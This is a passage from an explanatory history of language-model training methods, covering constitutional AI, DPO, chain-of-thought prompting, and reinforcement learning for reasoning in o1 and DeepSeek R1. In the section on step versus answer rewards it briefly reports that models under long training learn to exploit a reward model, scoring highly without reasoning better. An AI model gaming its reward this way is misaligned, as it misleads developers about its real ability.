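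The method has two stages. In the first, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it. For example, if the request is for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, the first answer might recommend an app, the criticism might be that this invades the neighbour's privacy, and the new answer would advise against it. The model can repeat this with other principles, and the developer then fine-tunes a model on the final answers.

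The second stage works like RLHF, except that a language model, instead of a person, reads two answers and chooses the one that better fits a principle. A reward model then learns from these choices. Bai and colleagues used about ten principles, whereas RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human comparisons. They still used human comparisons for helpfulness.

People judged the resulting model less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human feedback. Bai and colleagues had told these judges to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which probably helped the new model. Even so, the experiment showed that AI feedback could replace much of the human labour. Developers could now change what a model learns to avoid by editing a short list instead of collecting new comparisons.

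### Stanford removes the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They started from a known result about the penalised reward R. The model that maximises it gives each answer the probability

p_new = p_old × e^(r/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities of all possible answers to a request add up to 1. Calculating Z would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, which is impractical. But the formula can also be solved for the reward:

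r = β × ln(p_new / p_old) + β × ln(Z)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Z is the same for both answers because they respond to the same request, so it cancels out. A developer can then calculate how strongly the language model itself favors one answer over the other, and train it directly to match people's choices.

Suppose β is 0.5, and training has made the chosen answer twice as likely as it was in the original model and the rejected answer half as likely. The difference in reward is 0.5 × (ln 2 − ln 0.5), or 0.69, which corresponds to a 67% probability that a person would prefer the chosen answer. Further training would raise that probability.

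In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, direct preference optimization (DPO) did at least as well as standard RLHF at controlling the sentiment of text, summarising and holding a short dialogue. It also needs less computing power, because the model doesn't have to write new answers during training. But the comparisons can become outdated as the model changes. Ziegler and colleagues had already seen this problem with RLHF. On one summary dataset, labellers preferred the model trained with fresh comparisons to the one trained with a fixed set 71% of the time.

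### What developers still use

All these methods remain in use in some form. Instruction tuning has become part of ordinary fine-tuning, although the examples now often come from other models. Microsoft trained its 2026 model on both human preferences and AI feedback. Anthropic still trains Claude with a constitution and published a new version of that document in January 2026.

DPO spread quickly among developers of downloadable models. Meta used it in the last stage of training Llama 4 in 2025, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes its appeal to simpler software and more stable training. Developers of the strongest closed models haven't disclosed whether they use it. In mathematics and programming, reinforcement learning on checkable answers has replaced much of the training on human preferences, which now matter most where no program can check the answer.

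### The role of safety researchers

Much of this work came from people worried about AI safety. Christiano and colleagues wanted to avoid programs that maximise a simple reward without doing what people want. Stiennon and colleagues were concerned about future systems whose mistakes would be harder to notice, and Bai and colleagues were concerned about supervising systems more capable than people. InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's alignment team, which studied how to make AI systems do what people intend.

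This concern drew them to tasks in which a good result is hard to define, and most requests to a chatbot turned out to be of this kind. In 2017, they taught a simulated robot to do backflips, which a company that wanted only a better product would have had little reason to do. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had done more than a hundredfold increase in size to make language models helpful to OpenAI's customers.

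Other groups had different motives. Knox and Stone wanted people without technical training to be able to teach a program, the French group wanted to control robots, Google wanted models that needed no examples, and the Stanford group wanted a simpler procedure. Since several groups were already training on human judgments of text by 2019, someone else would probably have applied RLHF to large language models, though perhaps years later. The safety researchers worked on the problem for longer than most. Paul Christiano co-wrote all four papers that lead from the backflip experiment to InstructGPT. Jan Leike worked on the first of them at DeepMind and later co-led the OpenAI team that produced InstructGPT.

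## Who found that models answer better when they write out their steps?

In January 2022, Google researchers named chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and were the first to test it widely. Researchers at DeepMind and Oxford had trained a network on written steps in 2017, and a team from Google and MIT put worked steps into prompts in late 2021. Players of a text adventure game seem to have noticed in July 2020, soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, that writing out steps improved a model's answers.

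### One problem, with and without steps

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) ask a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt begins with a solved problem about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each. If the solution gives only the answer, 11, the model also replies with just a number, 27, which is wrong. If the solution first shows that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is right.

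In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to the fixed amount of computation a transformer does before it produces each token. A model with 175 billion parameters does about 350 billion operations per token, whether the problem has one step or ten. It also has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of the layers before it. If the model writes the answer first, it has to do every step in one pass through those layers. Once it has written "3", it can use that result from the first layer onwards when it produces the next tokens, and only has to add 3 and 6.

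Wei and colleagues tested several explanations with LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. They used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and varied what the solved examples in the prompt contained:

| Content of the examples | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% |
| Row of dots, then answer | 6.4% |
| Answer, then steps in words | 6.1% |
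| Steps in words, then answer | 14.3% |

The dots gave the network extra tokens, and so extra computation, but didn't help. This fits the explanation above, because a dot can't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer. Steps written after the answer come too late to affect it. Equations alone helped with problems that take one or two steps, but the GSM8K problems were apparently too hard to turn directly into an equation.

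The written steps are not a full record of how the model reaches its answer. In one problem, a third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go to eat. LaMDA calculated 12 for each group and then correctly gave 12 as the number left, without writing out the subtraction. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes more recent work in which researchers removed half of the written reasoning and the model did almost as well.

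### Written steps before 2022

Wang Ling and colleagues at DeepMind and Oxford wanted a network to solve algebra word problems. Learning this from questions and answers alone is hard because many calculations could lead to the same answer. For *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), they collected 100,000 samples with written explanations and trained a network to produce the explanation along with the answer. Wei and colleagues credit them with pioneering the use of ordinary language for the steps, where others had used formal notation.

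OpenAI applied the idea to a pretrained model, GPT-3. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a dataset of about 8,500 math problems with worked solutions. GPT-3 solved 33% of the test problems after fine-tuning on worked solutions. The team then trained a second model, a verifier, to judge whether a solution was correct. When GPT-3 wrote many solutions and the verifier picked the best, the score rose to 55%.

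Both projects needed thousands of written solutions for training. Maxwell Nye, an MIT student visiting Google, showed with colleagues, most of them at Google, that a handful could be enough. Their models wrote intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before the answer. To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86.

They first fine-tuned models of up to 1 billion parameters on sums with up to eight digits. Models trained without a scratchpad failed completely on nine- and ten-digit sums, while those trained with one improved with size. The team also tried prompting alone. Given four solved examples, a 137-billion-parameter model evaluated 20.1% of polynomials correctly with a scratchpad and 8.8% without one. On short computer programs, the scratchpad raised the share of correctly predicted results from 11% to 26.5%,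 although the team used slightly looser scoring for the higher figure.

Later accounts of the original scratchpad work often leave out its prompting experiments. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, presents the scratchpad as a supervised training method. An earlier survey, *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), notes that Nye's team used both training and prompting before the chain-of-thought paper appeared.

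### What AI Dungeon players found

Players of AI Dungeon and early GPT-3 testers discovered in July 2020 that the model answers better when it writes out its steps, according to *NN Inner Monologue* by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who was testing GPT-3 himself at the time. In AI Dungeon, a language model continues a story after each thing the player types, and by that month the premium version ran on GPT-3. The model failed at most simple arithmetic when users asked directly, but could often do it if they had a character in the story work through the problem step by step. Gwern calls the later academic versions rediscoveries. Alex Reisner, a staff writer at *The Atlantic*, told the story in April 2026 under the headline "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning".

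Some of the original posts survive. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists discussions on the anonymous message board 4chan, including a screenshot of a fictional character doing arithmetic, and two tweets from 17 July 2020. It also lists a post by the user blixt, who found that adding an "internal monologue" in parentheses helped GPT-3.

The most detailed example is Zach Robertson's 2020 blog post *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*. Robertson used GPT-3, through the game AI Dungeon, to add up a list of numbers. He asked the model how to split the task into two steps, then ran one copy of the game to take the next number off the list and another to keep the running total. It worked after some mistakes with larger sums. He called the idea unoriginal but knew of no earlier implementation. A reader who pasted in the same opening question got a muddled reply, and Robertson answered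 that the user has to keep correcting the model.

These posts are good evidence that several people noticed the effect and described it publicly about a year and a half before Google's paper, but weak evidence of how well it worked. Players could ask again when they disliked a reply, had more reason to post successes than failures, and sometimes supplied part of the reasoning themselves. None of the posts seems to include a success rate over a fixed set of problems.

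At least one of these early users also gave a reason for writing out the steps. *Misc. GPT-3 Information*, a set of notes on GitHub, quotes Gwern's advice to turn a hard problem into a multi-step dialogue, because GPT-3 can solve only what fits into one pass through the network. Nye's team gave essentially the same reason in 2021. Wei and colleagues don't cite the AI Dungeon posts, and published sources don't show whether they had seen them.

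In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Andy Matuschak suggests that safety tests before release may miss important abilities, since researchers took a year and a half to get from the GPT-3 paper to Google's, even with a public model to study. The posts from 2020 suggest that people who spent their time playing with the model discovered this ability sooner than those who published research on it.

### Google's test

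Jason Wei had also led Google's work on instruction tuning, and one of his eight co-authors, Quoc Le, had co-written the 2015 paper on pretraining. The team wrote eight solved problems by hand and put them before every question in four of their five mathematics benchmarks. They tested five families of models from Google and OpenAI.

The best-known result is for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. It solved 17.9% of the GSM8K problems when the examples showed only answers and 56.9% when they showed steps. With eight examples that showed steps, it did slightly better than OpenAI's fine-tuned GPT-3 with its verifier. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, scored higher, at 63.1%. The current text of the paper cites results from May 2022, so the PaLM figures may have been added after the original January version.

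Smaller models didn't benefit, and most of those with fewer than 10 billion parameters got worse:

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
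| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Wei and colleagues concluded that writing out steps helps only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Their own figures show that this threshold is too strict, since the method tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM but only doubled that of the much larger LaMDA. Size evidently matters, but so does something else, perhaps the training data.

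Small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense. When asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire, even the middle-sized PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest PaLM first converted the length to 48 inches and got 8. Gwern points out that mistakes also compound. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes five steps without an error only 59% of the time, compared with 95% if it gets each step right 99% of the time.

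The gains didn't depend on one person's way of writing. LaMDA scored 6.5% when the examples gave only answers. It scored 15.5% and 17.6% when two other members of the team wrote their own steps for the same eight problems, and about 12.6% with examples taken from GSM8K, which had steps written by hired workers. The method also helped outside mathematics. PaLM's accuracy in judging whether statements about sports were plausible rose from 80.5% to 95.4%. The method didn't help with problems that needed only one step.

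### "Let's think step by step"

In May 2022, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, by Kojima, Gu and colleagues, showed that the solved examples were unnecessary. Takeshi Kojima and most of his colleagues were at the University of Tokyo, and Shixiang Shane Gu was at Google. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write its reasoning. They then gave that reasoning back to the model with a second prompt asking for the final answer.

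Most of their tests used a version of InstructGPT, which anyone could pay OpenAI to use:

| Prompt | GSM8K | MultiArith (easier problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 10.4% | 17.7% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 15.6% | 33.8% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 40.7% | 78.7% |
| Eight examples with steps | 48.7% | 93.0% |

The phrase gave most of the benefit of Google's examples, even though it contains no information about how to solve a problem. The model must therefore have learned to work through such problems in training, and the examples mainly prompted it to do so. The phrase did not consistently improve answers on two sets of commonsense questions. Current reasoning models usually don't need such a phrase because developers train them to write out steps.

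### What Google originated

Wei and colleagues have a clear claim to the name "chain of thought" and to the first systematic test, but a weaker claim to the few-example method, because Nye's team had already put worked steps into prompts. The two projects were closely connected, since Maarten Bosma worked on both and Wei's team thanked several of Nye's co-authors for discussions. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* treats scratchpads and chains of thought as two names for one technique, which combines OpenAI's use of examples in prompts with Ling's written explanations. Wei's team added a version in ordinary language that worked on many kinds of problem, whereas Nye's team had used a special format for each type of calculation.

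The idea of having a network write out the steps to an answer goes back at least to Ling's group. The 2020 users have the best claim to noticing that a large pretrained model could do this on request. Prompting requires access to a large model but not the money to train one. OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to outsiders, so people playing a game could discover something that OpenAI had not reported.

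## Who first trained models to reason with reinforcement learning?

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first model to show how much large-scale reinforcement learning could improve reasoning, but OpenAI kept the method secret. DeepSeek published a method that achieved similar results in January 2025, and Moonshot published another within days. The underlying ideas were older. University College London and DeepMind independently developed a related method for board games in 2017, and researchers at Stanford and Google adapted it to written reasoning in 2022.

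### Learning from right and wrong attempts

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a program checks the final answer of each attempt, so no one has to mark the individual steps. Training reinforces all the steps in a correct solution, including any bad ones. But over many problems, useful habits such as double-checking a result appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones, so they become more common.

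DeepSeek's version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far the rewards typically lie from their average. A positive advantage makes an attempt's tokens more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and a larger number means a stronger push. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, four attempts might give these results:

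| Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | none |

A rare success gets a bigger push than a common one.

GRPO is a simplified form of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a 2017 OpenAI method widely used for RLHF. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the language model, to predict from a partial solution how well it will turn out. This is hard for long solutions, because the model may later notice a mistake and start again. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that developers often run GRPO with far more attempts per problem, since an attempt's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group.

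Both methods limit how much a single update can change the model. If the limit is 20%, for example, a token in a correct attempt gets no further push once it is 1.2 times as likely as when the model wrote it. GRPO also penalizes the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself, much as RLHF does.

GRPO was probably not essential. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with PPO on competition mathematics. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting, but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO took less computation and was easier to tune.

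### Expert iteration in board games

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, trained a program at University College London to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The program combined a neural network, which can suggest a move at once, with a slower search that simulates thousands of continuations. They called the method expert iteration:

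1. The network plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The search, guided by the network, finds a better move in each position.
3. The network learns to imitate those moves.
4. The improved network guides a stronger search, and the cycle repeats.

The search became much stronger when guided by a network trained to imitate it, winning 97% of its games against the same search without a network. Doubling the number of simulations gave the unguided search a win rate of only 56%. After several rounds of expert iteration, the program beat MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion, in 75% of games when both ran 10,000 simulations per move.

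DeepMind independently developed the same method for AlphaGo Zero, its program for the board game Go. Anthony and colleagues released the first version of their paper after DeepMind had submitted its own but before DeepMind's was published, so neither group could have copied the other's publication. Anthony and colleagues estimate that DeepMind used about 100,000 times as much computation for training as they did. DeepMind's AlphaZero then reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi, according to *Policy Gradient Search* (2019).

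Board games suit this kind of training because even a program that plays at random wins some games against itself, which gives it something to learn from. A randomly initialized network would almost never solve a mathematics problem, so applying the method to mathematics required a model that could already solve some, which pretraining provided.

### STaR applies the idea to written reasoning

In early 2022, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues at Stanford and Google Research used a similar cycle to train a language model on its own reasoning (*STaR*). They started from GPT-J, a freely available model with 6 billion parameters. They showed it a few solved examples and had it write out its reasoning on thousands of questions. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the fine-tuned model to produce the next round of reasoning.

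A model that learns only from its successes eventually stops solving new problems. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer to each question it had missed and asked it to explain that answer. For example, if the model is told that the place you put your grapes just before checking out is a "grocery cart", it can reason that the answer must be a place for groceries. They then removed the hint and trained the model as if it had produced the reasoning without help.

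On commonsense questions, the trained model scored 72.5%, almost matching the 73.0% of a model 30 times as large that had been trained to answer directly. In arithmetic, the original model, given a few examples, got fewer than 1% of two-digit additions right. After 16 rounds of STaR, it got 89.5% right on sums of up to five digits. A version trained on 10,000 sums without written steps reached 76.3%.

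Zelikman and colleagues say expert iteration inspired their procedure, and they show that it approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They also cite an OpenAI project that had already used expert iteration to train a language model to prove theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Stanford and Google therefore have a good claim to originating the method for reasoning in ordinary language, but OpenAI was working on a closely related problem at about the same time.

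In STaR, unlike GRPO, wrong attempts have no direct effect on the model. *DeepSeekMath* tests how much this matters on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on correct attempts worked better when the attempts came from the current model rather than the original one, especially late in training. GRPO, which also lowers the probability of bad attempts, worked better still. But GRPO used graded scores from a reward model, so the penalty for bad attempts may not account for the whole difference.

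### Should the reward go to the steps or the answer?

Rewarding a model only for its final answer can give full credit to wrong reasoning. Suppose a model is asked how many pens there are in three boxes of 4 plus 2 loose pens, and it writes that 3 × 4 = 10 and 10 + 2 = 14. Both steps are wrong, but the model gets full credit because the answer is right. The alternative is to judge each step, which takes far more human labour.

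In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps, using school word problems. Feedback on answers was enough to get correct answers and needed fewer human labels. Feedback on steps, or an approximation of it, produced sounder reasoning. Uesato and colleagues recommended rewarding answers when a reliable and complete check exists, and steps otherwise.

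OpenAI reached a different conclusion with harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found that feedback on steps clearly worked better than feedback on final answers on MATH, a set of competition problems. Their best model solved 78% of a representative sample. They also released the 800,000 human judgments of individual steps used to train it. Shao and colleagues estimated that about 20% of these judgments were wrong.

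Early in 2024, DeepSeek's results also favoured rewarding steps, as GRPO did better in the small-model test when each step had its own reward. But DeepSeek dropped step rewards when it trained R1. Guo and colleagues explain that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether it is correct. They also found that a model under long training learns to exploit a reward model, getting high scores without reasoning better. This is much harder to do when the reward comes from simply comparing the model's answer with the known one.

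DeepSeek also tried the kind of search used in AlphaGo, but had little success. There are far more ways to continue a text than legal moves in a chess position, and DeepSeek couldn't train a network to judge partial solutions well enough to guide the search. The two most elaborate ideas from earlier work were therefore unnecessary for R1, although OpenAI may have made more use of them.

### OpenAI shows the result

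OpenAI announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* on 12 September 2024. The model ranked in the 89th percentile in competitive programming and answered a set of science questions more accurately than people with doctorates. Its score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest that helps select the US olympiad team, would have placed it among the top 500 students in the country.

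OpenAI disclosed little about how it had done this. It said that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that performance kept improving with more training and more time to think. In an October talk, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), three of the researchers described how the model had learned to break problems into smaller steps and correct its errors. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm or the training problems, and it hid the model's reasoning from users, apart from a few samples. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggested thinking of o1 as an extension of "think step by step" prompting.

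The people who worked on o1 give some idea of its origins. They include Hunter Lightman, the first-named author of OpenAI's paper on step rewards. He appears with two colleagues in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, whose hosts describe o1 as the most general combination yet of language models and AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning. Neither Lightman's involvement nor the hosts' description establishes that o1 used step rewards or tree search.

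Two months after o1, the Allen Institute for AI published an open version of part of the method. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a final training stage called "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", a name that other researchers soon adopted. The institute released its models, data and code. The reinforcement learning stage came after fine-tuning and training on preferences, so the project didn't test whether a model could learn to reason mainly through reinforcement learning.

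### DeepSeek publishes a recipe

DeepSeek tested this with R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues started from the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3 and skipped fine-tuning on human examples, which they suspected would limit what the model could discover. They asked it to write its reasoning and then its answer, between markers that a program could recognise. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and the format was right.

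At each training step, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. Over 10,400 steps, its average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the revised text of the paper. When it made 16 attempts at each problem and gave the most common answer, it scored 86.7%. The version of DeepSeek-V3 that DeepSeek had fine-tuned in the usual way scored 39.2%.

R1-Zero's solutions also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands without any explicit reward for length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. Some of the improvement depended on the length limit, since accuracy and length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to about 65,000 tokens.

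R1-Zero was not a good product. It mixed English and Chinese, and its reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four further stages, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have since updated, sets out in order:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning.
2. Use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
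3. Have the resulting model write many solutions, keep the good ones, and fine-tune on about 800,000 examples, a quarter of them for tasks such as writing and translation.
4. Use reinforcement learning again, on both checkable problems and general requests, with reward models to score the general ones.

These stages did much more for usability than for mathematics:

| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 and a first round of reinforcement learning | R1 |
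|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Following instructions | 46.6% | 72.0% | 83.3% |
| Open-ended requests (win rate) | 24.7% | 55.8% | 87.6% |

The initial fine-tuning had temporarily cut the AIME score to 59.0%, which gives some support to DeepSeek's suspicion about human examples.

The 2024 contest's problems were public before R1's release, so they could have been in the training data. The 2025 contest took place after the release, so neither model could have seen its problems. R1 solved 75% of them, close to o1's 80%.

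Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 appeared within days of R1. Moonshot also trained its model with reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, without tree search, step rewards or a network that predicts how a partial solution will turn out. The two companies arrived at similar, fairly simple recipes about four months after o1, which suggests that OpenAI's announcement and the published research were enough for a capable team to work out the rest of the method.

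R1 had more influence on other researchers than o1 did, because they could download the model and read how DeepSeek had made it. The computer scientist Huan Sun told Scientific American that almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models might have been inspired by R1 in some way. The article, *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reported the R1 paper's publication in *Nature* after peer review.

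### How independent was R1?

DeepSeek was already working on reinforcement learning for mathematics when it published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1. But that project limited attempts to 1,024 tokens, and reinforcement learning raised the model's MATH score only from 46.8% to 51.7%. Between then and R1, DeepSeek moved to a far larger model, much longer attempts and much more training. By the time it released R1, o1 had made all of these changes look worthwhile. DeepSeek hasn't said how much o1 influenced its plans. It probably already had the method and gained some confidence from o1 that scaling it up would work.

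The more serious charge was that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. On 28 January 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of this but gave no details (Fortune, 2025). Training on a stronger model's outputs can be very effective. Guo and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on the AIME after fine-tuning on examples generated with R1, compared with 47.0% after long reinforcement learning instead. If DeepSeek had trained R1 on reasoning from o1, it would have skipped much of the difficult part of teaching a model to reason.

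DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, *Scientific American* reports. DeepSeek acknowledges in the paper that the web pages used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI models, and that the model may have learned from them indirectly, but says it didn't include them deliberately.

DeepSeek also offers as evidence an experiment that applied its method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model Alibaba released in August 2024, before any o1 output could have reached its training data. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version and 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. It is unclear whether DeepSeek ran the experiment before o1 came out, but the result shows that the method can improve reasoning without examples from o1. It doesn't show how much DeepSeek-V3, a much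 larger model, gained from OpenAI's text.

Copying o1's reasoning would also have been difficult, because OpenAI hid nearly all of it. DeepSeek could have collected final answers from o1, or complete solutions from older models, but these would not have taught R1-Zero to write thousands of tokens of reasoning with frequent corrections. Other developers have since used DeepSeek's published method to improve their own models, which would be hard to explain if R1's results had come mainly from copying. DeepSeek hasn't released its training data, so outsiders can't rule out some use of OpenAI's outputs. But the evidence supports DeepSeek's central claim that reinforcement learning produced most of R1-Zero's improvement.

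OpenAI therefore has the best claim to making the method work at large scale, and DeepSeek to making it widely available, though neither originated the basic idea.

### Does the training teach new abilities?

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only make it more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts. In ten attempts, it has a 97% chance of at least one correct answer. If training raises the success rate to 80%, a user who asks once will see a big improvement, even though the model could already solve the problem.

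Researchers can separate the two by giving the model many attempts and counting a problem as solved if any attempt is right. *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning didn't improve this measure but did make the correct answer more likely to be the most common one. Shao and colleagues concluded that their training had probably not improved the model's fundamental abilities, and thought the narrow choice of training problems might be one reason.

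The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati gives a similar account of R1 in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. He says that training can move the correct answer to first place if it is already among a model's 15 most probable guesses. Guo and colleagues partly agree, writing that DeepSeek-V3 had seen a lot of mathematical reasoning and code in pretraining, so it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. When they tried the method on smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, it did not meaningfully improve their AIME results. Their later success with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that specialises in mathematics, suggests that relevant knowledge matters as well as size.

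Some results are harder to explain as training selecting abilities the model already had. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from random play and became stronger than any earlier program. STaR trained a model that could hardly add two-digit numbers to add five-digit numbers fairly reliably, although hints containing the correct answers helped. In both cases, each round of training enabled the system to solve slightly harder problems, which gave it something new to learn from in the next round.

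*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps reconcile these findings. The researchers trained models on artificial problems so that they knew exactly what each model had already seen. Reinforcement learning enabled models to solve problems they had previously failed to solve in 128 attempts, but only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult for the model without being out of reach.

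This would explain why the method produced large gains only in 2024. In 2022, STaR's 6-billion-parameter model could learn to add and to answer commonsense questions, but competition mathematics was too hard for it. By late 2024, pretrained models could solve some competition problems, and reinforcement learning could build on those successes. The developers who improved pretraining therefore deserve part of the credit for o1 and R1.

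## What do counts of innovations by organization show?

Google leads widely in one count of the innovations behind large language models and narrowly in another. The size of the lead depends on which models the researchers examined, how finely they divided large innovations, and which of an author's employers they credited. A third study weighs innovations by the computation they save, and attributes most of the savings to Google's transformer and DeepMind's Chinchilla correction. All three leave out closed models and include little about training data or recent post-training.

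### The ten largest documented models of 2023

In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) studied the ten language models trained with the most compute, counting only models their developers had described publicly. The ten included Google's PaLM, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and Meta's first LLaMA. From a survey of the field, the researchers listed 26 innovations that came at least partly from companies, traced each to its earliest publication, and recorded which of the ten models used it.

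Google, not counting DeepMind, originated 14 of the 26 innovations, and the ten models adopted them 55 times. OpenAI originated five, with 19 adoptions, and Meta originated three, with 13. The other four came from DeepMind, NVIDIA, Baidu and Zhuiyi, a small company in Shenzhen. Counting papers gives a very different ranking. Microsoft published more AI papers than Google between 2010 and 2023 but has no innovation on the list, while OpenAI published the fewest papers of the 23 companies compared.

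Part of Google's lead comes from how the researchers divided up its work. Five of its 14 innovations come from just two papers. The researchers count the transformer, its two-part translation version and its method of marking word order as three innovations, though all come from the 2017 paper. The other two come from the Google paper that OpenAI drew on for GPT, which was about generating Wikipedia articles.

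Some of the credits are also debatable. The researchers credited layer normalization to Google because Geoffrey Hinton worked there as well as at the University of Toronto, although it was mainly Toronto work. They credited instruction tuning to OpenAI for InstructGPT, although Google and BigScience had published the method months earlier. They left out innovations that came only from universities, such as Adam, a widely used training algorithm from Amsterdam and Toronto. The same rule would exclude the original attention mechanism, which came from Montreal.

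Cottier and colleagues advise particular caution with this part of their study and call their choices "somewhat arbitrary". Dropping just one innovation, the use of examples in prompts, would put Meta ahead of OpenAI. Google would stay first after any such change, because its innovations had nearly three times as many adoptions as OpenAI's.

### Thirty-six innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) counts innovations from universities as well as companies. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the technical reports for Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors to list 36 pretraining innovations used in those models. He classified 29 as coming from industry and seven from academia. By country, 22 came only from the United States and six from China.

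Barnett didn't group the innovations by organization. The following count does so, using the main affiliation of each paper's authors:

| Organization | Number | Innovations |
|---|---|---|
| Google (without DeepMind) | 6 | Transformer, SwiGLU, grouped-query attention, SentencePiece, memory-efficient attention, GPipe |
| Meta | 6 | Removal of duplicate lines, rotary encoding for longer texts, fully sharded training, Llama 3 scaling laws, multi-token prediction, LLM.int8() |
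| DeepSeek | 5 | Small and shared experts, compressed attention, balancing without a penalty, a version of multi-token prediction, a test of fill-in-the-middle training |
| NVIDIA | 3 | Three methods of dividing a model among chips |
| Microsoft | 3 | ZeRO, ZeRO-Offload, 8-bit training |
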